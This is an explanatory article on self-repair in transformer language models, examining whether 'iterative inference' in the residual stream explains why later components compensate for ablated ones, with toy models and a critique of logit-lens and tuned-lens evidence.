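# Iterative inference in the residual stream as an explanation of self-repair in language models

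## What is self-repair, and what does iterative inference say about it?

Self-repair is the tendency of a language model to partly compensate when a researcher removes one of its components. If the component had been raising the score of the correct next word by some amount, removing it often lowers the score by less than that amount, because later components now contribute more or subtract less. Researchers first saw the effect in "backup" attention heads of GPT-2 Small. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it for whole layers of a larger model, and Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual attention heads on ordinary training text.

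Self-repair matters to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a model's internals how it arrives at its outputs. One of the field's standard experiments is to remove a part of the model and measure how the output changes. If the rest of the model compensates, the experiment understates what the part was doing. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that, for the same reason, adding up what each part contributes will overstate the damage from removing it.

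The iterative inference hypothesis is one proposed explanation of self-repair. Under this hypothesis, the model carries a running prediction of the next word through its layers, and many of the layers improve it. Removing a part of the model would then add error to the prediction, which later layers would reduce as they do other errors. Whether the hypothesis implies self-repair depends on what "improve" means, and the literature uses the term "iterative inference" for at least three different claims.

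### The residual stream and the logits

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). At each position, it gives a probability for every token that might come next. It first turns each token into a vector, called the embedding, which then passes through a stack of attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which brings in information from other positions in the text. An MLP layer consists of thousands of neurons and works on each position separately. Each layer reads the vector, computes something, and adds the result to the vector.

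Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Anything that adds to it is a component, whether an attention head, a whole attention layer, an MLP layer or a single neuron. If $C^i$ stands for the output of component $i$ at some position, and the embedding counts as a component too, then the final residual stream at that position is simply

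$$r = \sum_i C^i .$$

Each attention head adds its own term to this sum. Elhage and colleagues show that the matrix that produces an attention layer's output splits into one block per head, so the layer's output is the sum of its heads' separate outputs. The stream does no processing of its own, and what a component adds stays there unless a later component erases it. Some MLP neurons seem to do this. Their output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, so they read something from the stream and add its negative.

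To make a prediction, the model first normalises the final stream. In many recent models this step is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size $\sigma$ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. (LayerNorm, the older version, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates.) The model then multiplies the result by its output matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Rushing and Nanda shift the logits at each position to average zero before they measure anything.

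Since the stream is a sum, so is each logit. Let $w_t$ be the output row for token $t$, with each coordinate multiplied by the gain. Then

$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_i w_t \cdot C^i .$$

This is exact for a given run. But $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream, so removing one component also rescales the outputs of all the others.

### Direct effect

The direct effect of a component on token $t$ is its own term in that sum, $w_t \cdot C^i/\sigma$, with $\sigma$ taken from the clean run, the model's ordinary forward pass without any intervention. Measuring this effect is usually called direct logit attribution. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes it as an extension to single components of the logit lens, which reads the stream partway through the model as though it were already final. Only components at the position where the model makes the prediction can have a direct effect.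 Anything a head does at an earlier position can affect the prediction only through a later attention head.

The decomposition can have many terms. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies it to the gap between the logits of two candidate labels. In a Qwen model, 14 heads account for half of the direct change in that gap, and it takes 46 to reach 80 per cent. In SmolLM3, 8 heads account for half, and it takes 45 to reach 80 per cent.

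The direct effect leaves out the help a component gives to other components. A head might fetch the subject of a sentence so that a later MLP layer can retrieve a fact about it. The MLP layer then writes the answer, and the entire direct effect is attributed to that layer. This omission can be large. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers changed the output a great deal, though those layers had almost no direct effect.

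### Three ways to remove a component

To measure a component's full effect, researchers rerun the model with that component's output replaced and let the change affect later computation. This is called ablation, and it has three common forms. Zero ablation replaces the output with the zero vector, mean ablation with the component's average output over many texts, and resample ablation with the component's output on some other text.

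The choice of replacement affects the result. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* why zeros can mislead. If the stream has a large value along some direction for every text, and later layers have come to rely on it as a constant, setting it to zero does damage even though the value carried no information about the particular text. Using the average keeps the constant and removes only what varies. Resampling substitutes an output the component really produces, but it also imports content from an unrelated text, and any one substitution can mislead. McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative prompts for this reason and still saw results vary widely between prompts.

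*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that each of the three forms of ablation removes a different amount of the component's signal, and that this amount varies from prompt to prompt without the experimenter setting it. If so, measurements of repair from different ablations are not on a common scale.

For most of the layers and prompts that McGrath and colleagues tested, ablation reduced the logit by less than the direct effect suggested. They had expected it to reduce the logit by at least that much, because ablation deletes the component's own term from the logit and may also remove something later components depend on.

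### Self-repair as a number

Rushing and Nanda turn the discrepancy into a definition:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. An output resampled from an unrelated text has a direct effect near zero on that token, so $\Delta\text{DE}$ is roughly the negative of the original direct effect.

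Their example is a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. If nothing else in the model changed in response, ablating the head would lower that logit by 0.5. Suppose it falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, so the rest of the model has made up for three fifths of the head's direct effect. The table compares this case with four others that use invented figures.

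| Head's direct effect | Change in the logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | no repair |
| +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 | partial repair (Rushing and Nanda's example) |
| +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 | overcorrection: the model does better without the head |
| +0.5 | −0.9 | −0.4 | downstream breakage |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | partial repair of a head that had opposed the token |

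The meaning of a negative value therefore depends on the head's original effect. If the head had been helping the correct token, a negative value means that later components also did worse without it, presumably because they had been using its output. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as repair. If the head had been pushing the correct token down, a negative value indicates compensation, because removing the head should raise the token's logit and a model that compensates reverses part of that rise.

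Different mechanisms can also produce the same number. Rushing and Nanda split it into changes in the direct effects of later heads, changes in the direct effects of later MLP layers, and a remainder that they attribute to the final normalisation. That remainder can be positive even if no later component's output changes, because dividing by a smaller $\sigma$ enlarges every term that wasn't ablated.

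Even the share that comes from later components can arise in two different ways, which McGrath and colleagues illustrate with a toy model. A component writes $x$, which equals some input $u$ in the clean run, and a later component adds $f$, so the output is $y = x + f$. In one version $f = -x$, so the later component erases whatever the earlier one wrote and $y$ is always zero. In the other version $f$ is zero when the earlier component works and $u$ when it fails, so $y$ is always $u$. Setting $x$ to zero leaves the output unchanged in both versions but lowers the direct effect by $u$, so the formula above gives a self-repair of $u$. Yet only the replacement version contains anything like a backup. In the erasure version the later component was already cancelling the earlier one, and the ablation left it with nothing to cancel. McGrath and colleagues reserve the word "self-repair" for the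 replacement version. Rushing and Nanda's formula covers both, and their usage is more convenient for comparing experiments.

### The hypothesis

Rushing and Nanda offer iterative inference as a speculative explanation for why self-repair happens at all. Under this hypothesis, "each layer treats the input as a guess for the final output" and adds to it to bring that guess closer to the true next token. They claim this about many components, but not all.

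No layer has access to the true next token. At the moment of prediction, a layer is a fixed function of the residual stream. It can respond only to evidence in the stream about what the prediction still lacks, and training would have to have produced layers whose outputs tend to supply what is missing. In Rushing and Nanda's illustration, an early component writes into the stream a signal that some task needs doing, such as copying a name from earlier in the sentence. Several later heads can do this. The first of them to read the signal copies the name and probably also writes a signal that the task is done, so the others don't copy it too. If that head is ablated, the original signal is still in the stream with nothing to mark the task as done, and the next capable head copies the name.

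A model could instead consist of dedicated circuits, in which each component does one job and later components depend on the result. Suppose one head marks which name has occurred twice, a later head uses the mark to steer attention away from that name, and a third copies the remaining name. If we ablate the first head, the second has no mark to use, and nothing in the circuit would cause another head to supply one. We would therefore expect the later steps to fail.

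Rushing and Nanda think both kinds of organisation exist in the same model. They report anecdotally that induction heads (which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text) do not seem to undergo self-repair, and they suggest that some tasks are too basic or too demanding to depend on whichever head comes next.

### Three claims under one name

Other authors mean other things by iterative inference. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, who worked on image classifiers, defined it as movement down the loss surface, the loss being the measure of error that training minimises. Belrose and colleagues describe each layer of a language model as an incremental update to a latent prediction of the next token. For Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, the hypothesis is that transformers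 progressively refine their latent representations. These formulations contain three separable claims:

- (a) The prediction builds up gradually. Read partway through, the stream already yields a rough version of the final output, and the version gets closer with depth.
- (b) Each layer's update lowers the loss. If $h$ is the stream entering a layer and $F(h)$ is what the layer adds, then for small updates the loss changes by about $F(h)\cdot \partial\mathcal{L}/\partial h$, and the claim is that this product is negative.
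- (c) A layer's update depends on the error that remains. If the stream arrives with more of the prediction missing, the layer writes more of what is missing.

Claim (a) concerns the distance to the model's own final output, whereas (b) concerns the token that actually comes next, so a model that settles smoothly on a wrong answer could satisfy (a) but not (b). Neither claim implies self-repair. In a hypothetical four-layer model without normalisation, each layer adds exactly 1 to the logit of the correct token, whatever the other layers have written. The prediction builds up gradually as the logit climbs from 1 to 4, and every layer lowers the loss. Ablating any one layer leaves the final logit at 3, a drop exactly equal to that layer's direct effect, so there is no self-repair.

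For repair, a later layer has to behave differently because of the gap. Let $\delta$ be the change that an ablation has made in the stream by the time it reaches a later layer. That layer contributes to repair of token $t$ when

$$w_t \cdot \big[F(h+\delta) - F(h)\big]$$

has the opposite sign to $w_t \cdot \delta$: the ablation has pushed the token's logit one way, and the layer's response pushes it back. Of the three claims only (c) is about this difference, which is why only (c) speaks directly about repair. The condition is looser than the claim, however. A neuron that always writes against a particular head will also pass it, because the neuron writes less once the head is gone. To support (c) one has to show in addition that the layer responds to the shortfall in the prediction, and that takes a look at what the layer was doing in the clean run.

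This distinction is easy to overlook. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables, introduces iterative inference as the gradual improvement of a prediction, close to (a) and (b), and then cites self-repair as further support for it. If self-repair is used as evidence for the hypothesis, the hypothesis cannot also explain self-repair unless independent evidence supports (c). Decoding the stream at intermediate layers bears on (a), and comparing each layer's update with the gradient of the loss bears on (b). Evidence for (c) requires changing a layer's input and measuring how its output changes.

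## When would refining a prediction also repair it?

Researchers first proposed refinement to explain why some neural networks still work after being damaged. If each layer builds a new representation out of the previous one, removing a layer should leave the next layer with input it cannot use. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, found this in VGG, an image classifier without skip connections. When they removed any one layer from a 15-layer version, it misclassified around 90 per cent of the images in a ten-class task, which is no better than chance. Residual networks, whose layers add to a running vector as transformer layers do, lost only a little accuracy.

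A network can tolerate a missing layer without repairing anything. Veit and colleagues treat a residual network as an ensemble of short paths, many of which bypass any given layer. *On residual network depth* (2025) reviews attempts to formalise that view. Refinement is another explanation of this tolerance, and whether it also implies repair depends on what determines the size of each layer's update.

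### Layers as successive estimates

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that consecutive layers of such a network estimate the same features. They divide the network into stages, within which the representation keeps the same dimensions. Each stage consists of several blocks, a block being a few layers with one skip connection around them. The first block in a stage gives a rough value for every feature, and the later blocks improve those values without changing what the features stand for. Let $a_i^k$ be the value of feature $i$ after block $k$, and $A_i$ the value towards which the feature is converging. Their condition is that each block's estimate is right on average over the inputs $x$:

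$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[a_i^k - A_i\big] = 0 .$$

They tested this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer residual network. In the first three of its four stages, the average error stayed near zero and its spread shrank from block to block. In the fourth, the blocks tended to underestimate the values. This is some evidence for claim (a), that the result builds up gradually, but for image features rather than a prediction. It is also fairly weak, because the true $A_i$ is unknown, and if the stage's own final output stands in for it, the error has to reach zero at the end of the stage whatever the blocks do. The condition also doesn't restrict what a block's update depends on, since any updates that average zero will satisfy it.

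Greff and colleagues come closer to claim (c), that a layer's update depends on the remaining error, when they derive the formula for a Highway network. This is a relative of the residual network in which a learned gate $T$, between 0 and 1, decides how much of each value to replace. If $x$ is the current value and $H$ is the layer's new estimate, the output is

$$y = T H + (1-T)\,x = x + T\,(H - x).$$

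In the right-hand form, the layer closes a fraction $T$ of the gap between the current value and the new estimate. Greff and colleagues derive the formula as the combination of two unbiased estimates that has the least variance. If the errors of the two estimates are independent, the best $T$ is the old estimate's error variance divided by the sum of both variances. With variances of 3 for the old estimate and 7 for the new one, $T$ would be 0.3. A residual layer can do the same by adding $F(x) = T(H-x)$, but nothing in its architecture forces it to.

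They argue that networks survive the loss of a layer because deletion lowers the quality of the next layer's input without changing its kind, so the next layer "can still perform mostly the same operation". This explains why the harm is mild, but it explains repair only if the same operation produces a different output when its input is worse. The highway update meets this condition because, if $T$ and $H$ stay the same, the layer adds more when the value arrives too low. Layers that add a fixed amount, like those in the earlier four-layer example, don't adjust for a worse input.

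### Moving down the loss

Jastrzębski and colleagues approached refinement through the loss. Suppose we attach the network's final classifier directly to $h_j$, the representation entering block $j$, and call the resulting loss $\mathcal{L}(h_j)$. The block adds $F_j(h_j)$. To first order,

$$\mathcal{L}(h_{j+1}) = \mathcal{L}\big(h_j + F_j(h_j)\big) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_j) + F_j(h_j)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j},$$

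with an error that grows as the square of the update's size. Taking the same step for every block from $i$ to the end of the network, whose final representation is $h_N$, gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_N) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{N-1} F_j(h_j)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}.$$

Training lowers the left-hand side, so it favours updates that make the sum negative by pointing at least partly down the gradient of the loss. But this applies only to the sum, so one block may raise the loss if later blocks lower it by more. The approximation fails for blocks that make large updates.

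Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the prediction on four residual image classifiers. The cosine between a block's output and the gradient was negative for every block, and most strongly negative in the higher ones. Belrose and colleagues later found the same sign in a transformer. In the two classifier designs with no convolution on the skip path, the first few blocks changed the representation by up to twice its original norm, and removing them made accuracy collapse. In the two designs with such convolutions, the convolutions seem to have made these changes instead, and no single block mattered as much. Most of the higher blocks made small updates, and removing one of them did little harm. This isn't evidence of repair, because removing a small update would do little harm even if no other block compensated for it.

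The refinement was modest. The last five blocks of a 110-layer network mostly improved predictions on borderline images, where a change in probability of less than 10 per cent would make a wrong classification correct or a correct one wrong. The loss got worse on images that the network already classified correctly. This pattern slightly resembles claim (c), because the blocks helped more where the prediction was still in doubt. But it compares different images, and to test for repair we need to know what a block does with the same image when something earlier in the network is missing.

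### The update and its slope

The loss expansion contains only the clean-run update $F(h)$, but repair depends on the difference $F(h+\delta) - F(h)$, where $\delta$ is a deviation in the layer's input. When $\delta$ is small, this difference is approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ is the layer Jacobian, the matrix with entries $\partial F_a/\partial h_b$. We can't infer anything about $J$ from the fact that $F(h)$ points in a direction that reduces the loss, because a function's value at one point doesn't determine its derivative there.

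A layer that receives the deviation $\delta$ passes on $(I+J)\delta$, consisting of the original deviation, which the stream carries forward, plus the layer's response. If the ablation is in layer $j$ of $N$, the deviation at the end is roughly

$$\delta_{\text{final}} \approx (I+J_N)\cdots(I+J_{j+2})(I+J_{j+1})\,\delta .$$

Ignoring normalisation, the self-repair of token $t$ is $w_t\cdot(\delta_{\text{final}} - \delta)$. If every Jacobian is zero, the self-repair is also zero, no matter how much each layer lowered the loss in the clean run.

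Patrawala and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which $\delta$ is an eigenvector of the Jacobian with eigenvalue $\lambda$, so the layer turns $\delta$ into $(1+\lambda)\delta$. An eigenvalue of $-1$ cancels the deviation, zero leaves it unchanged, and a positive eigenvalue enlarges it. The models they measured have directions of each kind. It follows that eigenvalues between $-1$ and 0 shrink the deviation and those below $-1$ reverse its direction. But this case covers only layers that write along $\delta$ itself, and a later head might restore the token's logit by writing along another direction that also raises it. The sign condition for repair, with $J\delta$ as the layer's response, covers such heads too. For a large ablation, the linear approximation may be poor, and one has to run the layer on both the original and ablated inputs and compare the outputs.

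A network whose layers took gradient steps would partly repair itself. If $F(h) = -\eta\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial h$ for some step size $\eta$, then $J$ is $-\eta$ times the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so the update shifts against the deviation wherever the loss curves upwards. A negative cosine between the update and the gradient is a much weaker condition than the update being a gradient step.

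### A toy example

Suppose the stream holds a single number, the logit $x$ of the correct token, and there is no normalisation. The logit starts at zero, and each of ten layers adds $0.3\,(10-x)$, closing 30 per cent of the gap to a target of 10. This is both the highway update with $T=0.3$ and $H=10$ and gradient descent on the loss $\tfrac12(10-x)^2$ with a step size of 0.3. After $n$ layers the logit is $10\,(1-0.7^n)$, so after ten it is 9.72.

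In the clean run, the sixth layer raises the logit from 8.32 to 8.82, a direct effect of 0.50. If we delete this layer, the seventh layer receives 8.32 and adds 0.50 instead of 0.35. The eighth adds 0.35 instead of 0.25, and the remaining layers also add more than before. The final logit is 9.60, which is 0.12 lower than in the clean run. Self-repair is therefore 0.50 − 0.12 = 0.38, or 76 per cent of the direct effect.

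Now suppose the ten layers add the same amounts as constants (3.00, 2.10, 1.47 and so on), whatever their input. The clean run is identical at every layer. The prediction approaches the target as smoothly and the loss falls by the same amounts, so reading the intermediate layers of the clean run cannot distinguish the two models. But deleting the sixth layer now leaves the final logit at 9.21, with that layer's full contribution of 0.50 missing. The Jacobian of every layer is $-0.3$ in the first model and zero in the second.

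| Deleted layer | Direct effect in the clean run | Final logit if layers close the gap | Share repaired | Final logit if increments are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 9.60 | 96% | 6.72 |
| 3 | 1.47 | 9.60 | 92% | 8.25 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 9.60 | 76% | 9.21 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 9.60 | 30% | 9.54 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 9.60 | 0% | 9.60 |

Experiments on real models can test several predictions of the gap-closing model. Each layer after the deletion multiplies the shortfall by 0.7, so repair is graded and never complete. It is also spread over several layers. After the sixth layer is deleted, the four remaining layers put back 0.15, 0.11, 0.07 and 0.05. The share repaired grows with the number of layers left, and it is zero when the last layer is deleted. Any repair seen after removing a component with nothing downstream of it must therefore come from something else, such as the final normalisation.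 The model also predicts that repair never overshoots, because multiplying a shortfall by 0.7 cannot change its sign. If removing a helpful component leaves the correct token with a higher logit than before, either some layer adds back more than the whole shortfall or another mechanism is at work.

These predictions do not require every layer to close the same fraction of the gap. If layer $l$ closes a fraction $k_l$ between 0 and 1, the share repaired after deleting layer $j$ is

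$$1-\prod_{l>j}(1-k_l),$$

which behaves in the same way. The constant 9.60 in the table is more fragile, since it arises because deleting any one of ten identical layers leaves nine. With unequal fractions, the damage depends only on the fraction that the deleted layer used to close. In either case the damage from an ablation can be almost unrelated to the direct effect.

Real networks differ most obviously from the toy model in their early layers. The toy model predicts 96 per cent repair after the first layer is removed, but two of the image classifiers that Jastrzębski and colleagues studied lost most of their accuracy without their first layer. The toy model's layers all work on the same quantity from the start. If an early layer in a real network instead converts its input into the form that later layers operate on, removing it leaves those layers with nothing they can refine.

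*Is One Layer Enough?* found a similar divide in its tabular models. The experiment skipped one layer at a time and read the prediction after each later layer, using a decoder trained for that layer. Performance dipped and then recovered when the skipped layer was in the middle or late in the model, but generally did not recover when it was early. Reading the layers after the skipped one is a good way to tell the toy's two versions apart, because the ablated curve approaches the clean curve in the gap-closing version and runs parallel to it in the other. However, the experiment measured performance with ROC-AUC, which scores how well a model ranks cases and cannot exceed 1. Two runs whose logits differ by a constant amount can appear to converge only because both scores are approaching 1. Comparing logits would avoid this problem.

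Another test is to apply a layer repeatedly. If we applied the toy's last layer twenty more times, the logit would rise to 9.9998 and almost stop, because each application leaves less to add. When Jastrzębski and colleagues applied the last block of their 110-layer image classifier twenty extra times, the activations exploded. Once they scaled the block's output down, accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43 to 53 per cent, though there were only about 51 such images and loss on the whole test set went up. So the block's output pointed in a useful direction but did not shrink on its own as the error shrank. Training can apparently produce a layer that works when repeated. *Is One Layer Enough?* also reports a small model with one layer applied up to six times, which performed almost as well as a model with six separate layers. This doesn't show that separately trained layers come to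 behave like repetitions of one another.

### The evidence has to remain within reach

The toy has the number 10 built into every layer. A real layer has to work out its target from the stream, and the ablation may have changed the evidence for that target along with the prediction. Suppose a layer's update is $F(h) = T\,(H(h)-h)$, where $T$ is constant and the target $H$ now depends on the stream. After an ablation the update changes by

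$$F(h+\delta)-F(h) = T\,\big[H(h+\delta)-H(h)\big] - T\delta .$$

The last term is the repair we have seen so far, and the bracket is the shift in the target. If the target falls by as much as the prediction did, the two terms cancel and there is no repair. If the target falls by more, the later layers lower the prediction further.

Suppose the toy's first layer writes its 3.00 and also brings in evidence that the other nine rely on. If the same evidence is available to them elsewhere, deleting the first layer again gives a final logit of 9.60. If it isn't, and their target drops from 10 to 6, the logit ends at 5.76. This fall of 3.96 is larger than the layer's direct effect, so it counts as downstream breakage. With a target of 7, self-repair is exactly zero. Refinement is therefore compatible with repair, no repair and breakage. Testing it requires specifying beforehand which evidence a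 later layer would need and whether the ablation leaves that evidence in place.

Refining a prediction should often repair it too, because the stream keeps what earlier components wrote unless something erases it, and attention heads can go back to earlier positions in the text. Rushing and Nanda describe an experiment in which they gave backup heads in later layers the stream that the usual name-copying heads read. The backup heads began to copy the name, so the stream already contained the signal that a name was needed, in a form the later heads could use. But as Rushing and Nanda note, the intervention amounts to zero-ablating every component between the two sets of heads, which is much more than removing one head.

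Whether refinement repairs the prediction also depends on the form of ablation. The activations that resample ablation takes from another text may include evidence about how that text continues, so later layers that refine the prediction could move it towards the wrong token.

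## Do intermediate layers show a prediction being refined?

Reading the intermediate layers of a clean run can test claim (a), that the prediction builds up gradually, and gives some evidence on claim (b), that each layer lowers the loss. It cannot establish claim (c), that updates depend on the remaining error, because the gap-closing and fixed-increment toy models had identical clean runs. Most of the evidence comes from two methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens, and part of what they show is an artifact of the methods.

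### The logit lens

The logit lens, introduced in 2020, decodes the residual stream partway through a model as though it were the final one. We run the model on a text and save $h_\ell$, the stream entering layer $\ell$ at some position. We then apply the model's final normalisation, output matrix $W_U$ and softmax to $h_\ell$. Doing this at every layer gives a series of predictions of the same next token.

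The model's actual logits at that position are

$$W_U\,\text{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{l \ge \ell} F_l(h_l)\Big),$$

where the sum contains everything that the remaining layers add. The lens drops the sum:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell).$$

So a logit-lens reading is what the model would output if we zero-ablated every layer from $\ell$ onwards.

The architecture doesn't guarantee that this output will make sense. A model could rotate the stream at one layer and undo the rotation at a later one, which would leave its final predictions unchanged but make the layers in between decode to nonsense. Residual connections make this less likely, because a layer that adds nothing leaves the stream in its existing form. The lens works fairly well in GPT-2. The earliest layers often give nonsense or words that only fit the grammar, and later layers give better predictions. Belrose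 and colleagues describe the predictions as converging roughly monotonically to the final answer.

The method does much worse on some other models. On one example text in GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the current input token, which is rarely a plausible next word.

The logit lens can give biased predictions even when they are readable. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many texts, once for the lens and once for the model's final output. They then compared the two averages using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differ by only 0.0068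 bits, although the models have 160 million and 12 billion parameters. Part of any apparent refinement under the logit lens may therefore be this bias disappearing with depth.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues give two reasons for these failures. First, as with zero ablation, the lens drops updates whose average is not zero. If the later layers raise the logit of "the" by 2 on every text, a reading taken before those layers will always put that logit 2 too low, which divides the odds of "the" against any other token by about seven. Second, layers may represent the same feature differently. In Pythia 12B, the covariance of the stream's coordinates changes gradually with depth, and a few coordinates with very large variance appear around layer 4.

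The tuned lens corrects for both by adding a trained matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The vector can supply the average of the missing updates, and the matrix can convert the layer's representation into the one that the output matrix expects. The model itself stays fixed. If $p$ is its final distribution for a text and $q_\ell$ is the lens's distribution, training chooses $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise

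$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)\big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}.$$

The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the actual next token, so training doesn't reward it for finding information that the model never uses in its prediction.

On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and had lower perplexity (the exponential of the average loss). Its perplexity fell from layer to layer. A lens trained for one layer of Pythia 12B usually worked on neighbouring layers with only a modest increase in loss. This transfer supports refinement, which requires successive layers to work on the same quantity in roughly the same form.

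Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, trained tuned lenses on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent architectures that also add each layer's output to a running vector. As in transformers, perplexity fell monotonically with depth. In the Mamba models, which use the same matrix to embed tokens and produce logits, the earliest layers decoded to the input token.

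*Is One Layer Enough?* cites the tuned-lens work in support of the view that each layer updates the stream to improve the prediction. That work does support gradual build-up, but less strongly than the smooth curve suggests, because much of the curve's shape follows from how the lens works. After the last layer, the lens can match the model exactly by leaving the stream unchanged. Before that, each layer adds to the stream and usually leaves most of the earlier content in place, so the next lens can usually extract at least as much as the previous one. We should therefore expect a falling curve from almost any residual network that spreads its computation over many layers.

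Averaging over prompts smooths the curve further. If the right answer to each of ten prompts appears all at once, but at a different layer for each prompt, average accuracy rises by a tenth at each of those layers even though no prediction was refined. A model made of dedicated circuits could produce this curve if different prompts used circuits that finished at different depths.

### A prediction the model has not yet made

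The training of the tuned lens creates another problem. As Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) explain in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, this training distils the computations of the later layers into a single affine map, so the lens can perform some of those computations itself. If the residual stream at an early layer encodes only that the last token was "Barack", the lens can map that to the output direction for "Obama", even if no layer has yet done so.

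The gap-closing toy shows how far this can go. With $n$ layers left and a current logit of $x$, the final logit is

$$0.7^n\,x + 10\,(1-0.7^n),$$

which is an affine function of $x$. Suppose we train a tuned lens on many runs with different starting logits. It can learn $A = 0.7^n$ and $b = 10\,(1-0.7^n)$ and give the exact final logit at every layer. After five of the ten layers the stream holds 8.32, which is also what the logit lens reads, but the tuned lens already reads 9.72. The tuned curve is flat, as if the model had finished before it started.

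In the fixed-increment toy, the tuned lens is also exact at every layer, with $A = 1$ and $b$ equal to the sum of the remaining increments. The curves are again identical, and only the learned matrix differs. The tuned lens measures how much of the final prediction a linear map could extract from a layer, which can be much more than the model has put into usable form by that layer.

The tuned lens can also miss information. Štefánik and colleagues tested whether the stream at the last part of a long number still contained the earlier parts. In a Llama model with about a billion parameters, a probe (a small trained decoder) designed for the way models represent numbers recovered the part just before it with 99 per cent accuracy, while the tuned lens was far less effective on the same numbers. A layer with a poor tuned-lens prediction may therefore contain the relevant information in a form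 the lens does not decode.

### Early guesses at common words

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) use the tuned lens to argue that models guess first and refine later. They gave GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B passages from English Wikipedia, cut off at random points, and recorded the top prediction at each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus made up more than 75 per cent of the top predictions after the first layer, but about 33 per cent of the final predictions. By the last layer, about 80 per cent of the early guesses at common tokens had changed, as had nearly all the early guesses at rare ones.

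They explain this as a sensible response to limited information. Early layers have gathered little context, and without context the most common token is the best guess. But a tuned lens would produce the same pattern from a stream that contained no information at all. The lens is trained to minimise the average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ over many texts, where $p$ is the model's final distribution and $q$ is the lens's. If $q$ has to be the same for every text, the best choice is the average of the $p$'s. Suppose a model's final prediction is "the" on four texts out of ten and a different word on each of the other six. A lens with no information gives "the" a probability of 0.4 and the other words 0.1 each. Its top guess is therefore always "the", which comes from the lens's training rather than from any layer of the model, and this guess differs from the final prediction on six of the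 ten texts.

Gupta and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in two ways. They showed that the average probability the lens gives each token matches the model's final average, but this would also be true of the uninformed lens. In a more informative check, they retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers, which suggests that something in the early stream favours it. However, they did this for only one token, and it is unclear whether later layers use that part of the stream as a guess.

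The logit lens gives the opposite result for the same layers, with rare tokens dominating the early predictions. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens's failure to decode early layers and to the large number of rare tokens in the vocabulary. They are probably right, but the evidence that the model first guesses common words still depends on which lens is used.

The same problem affects one of their results about depth, because a lens that outputs common words by default will match the final prediction early whenever that prediction is a common word. When the model's final prediction is a determiner such as "the", it first reaches the top rank around layer 5 in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, whereas nouns, verbs and adjectives take until about layer 20.

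The results on facts are harder to explain that way. For answers three tokens long, the first token became the top prediction around layer 27 of Pythia-6.9B, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. For example, "City" takes less computation to predict after "New York" than "New" did. This is good evidence that the amount of computation needed varies with the prediction, although later tokens may again appear early partly because of the lens, which could learn to map "York" to "City" itself.

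### Does each layer lower the loss?

Claim (b) concerns the direction of a layer's update and can be tested without training a lens. Belrose and colleagues repeated on Pythia 6.9B an experiment that Jastrzębski and colleagues had run on image classifiers. They computed the cosine between each layer's update and the gradient of the loss over about 16 million tokens of text. At every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95 per cent of the time, which means the update pointed in a direction that lowers the loss.

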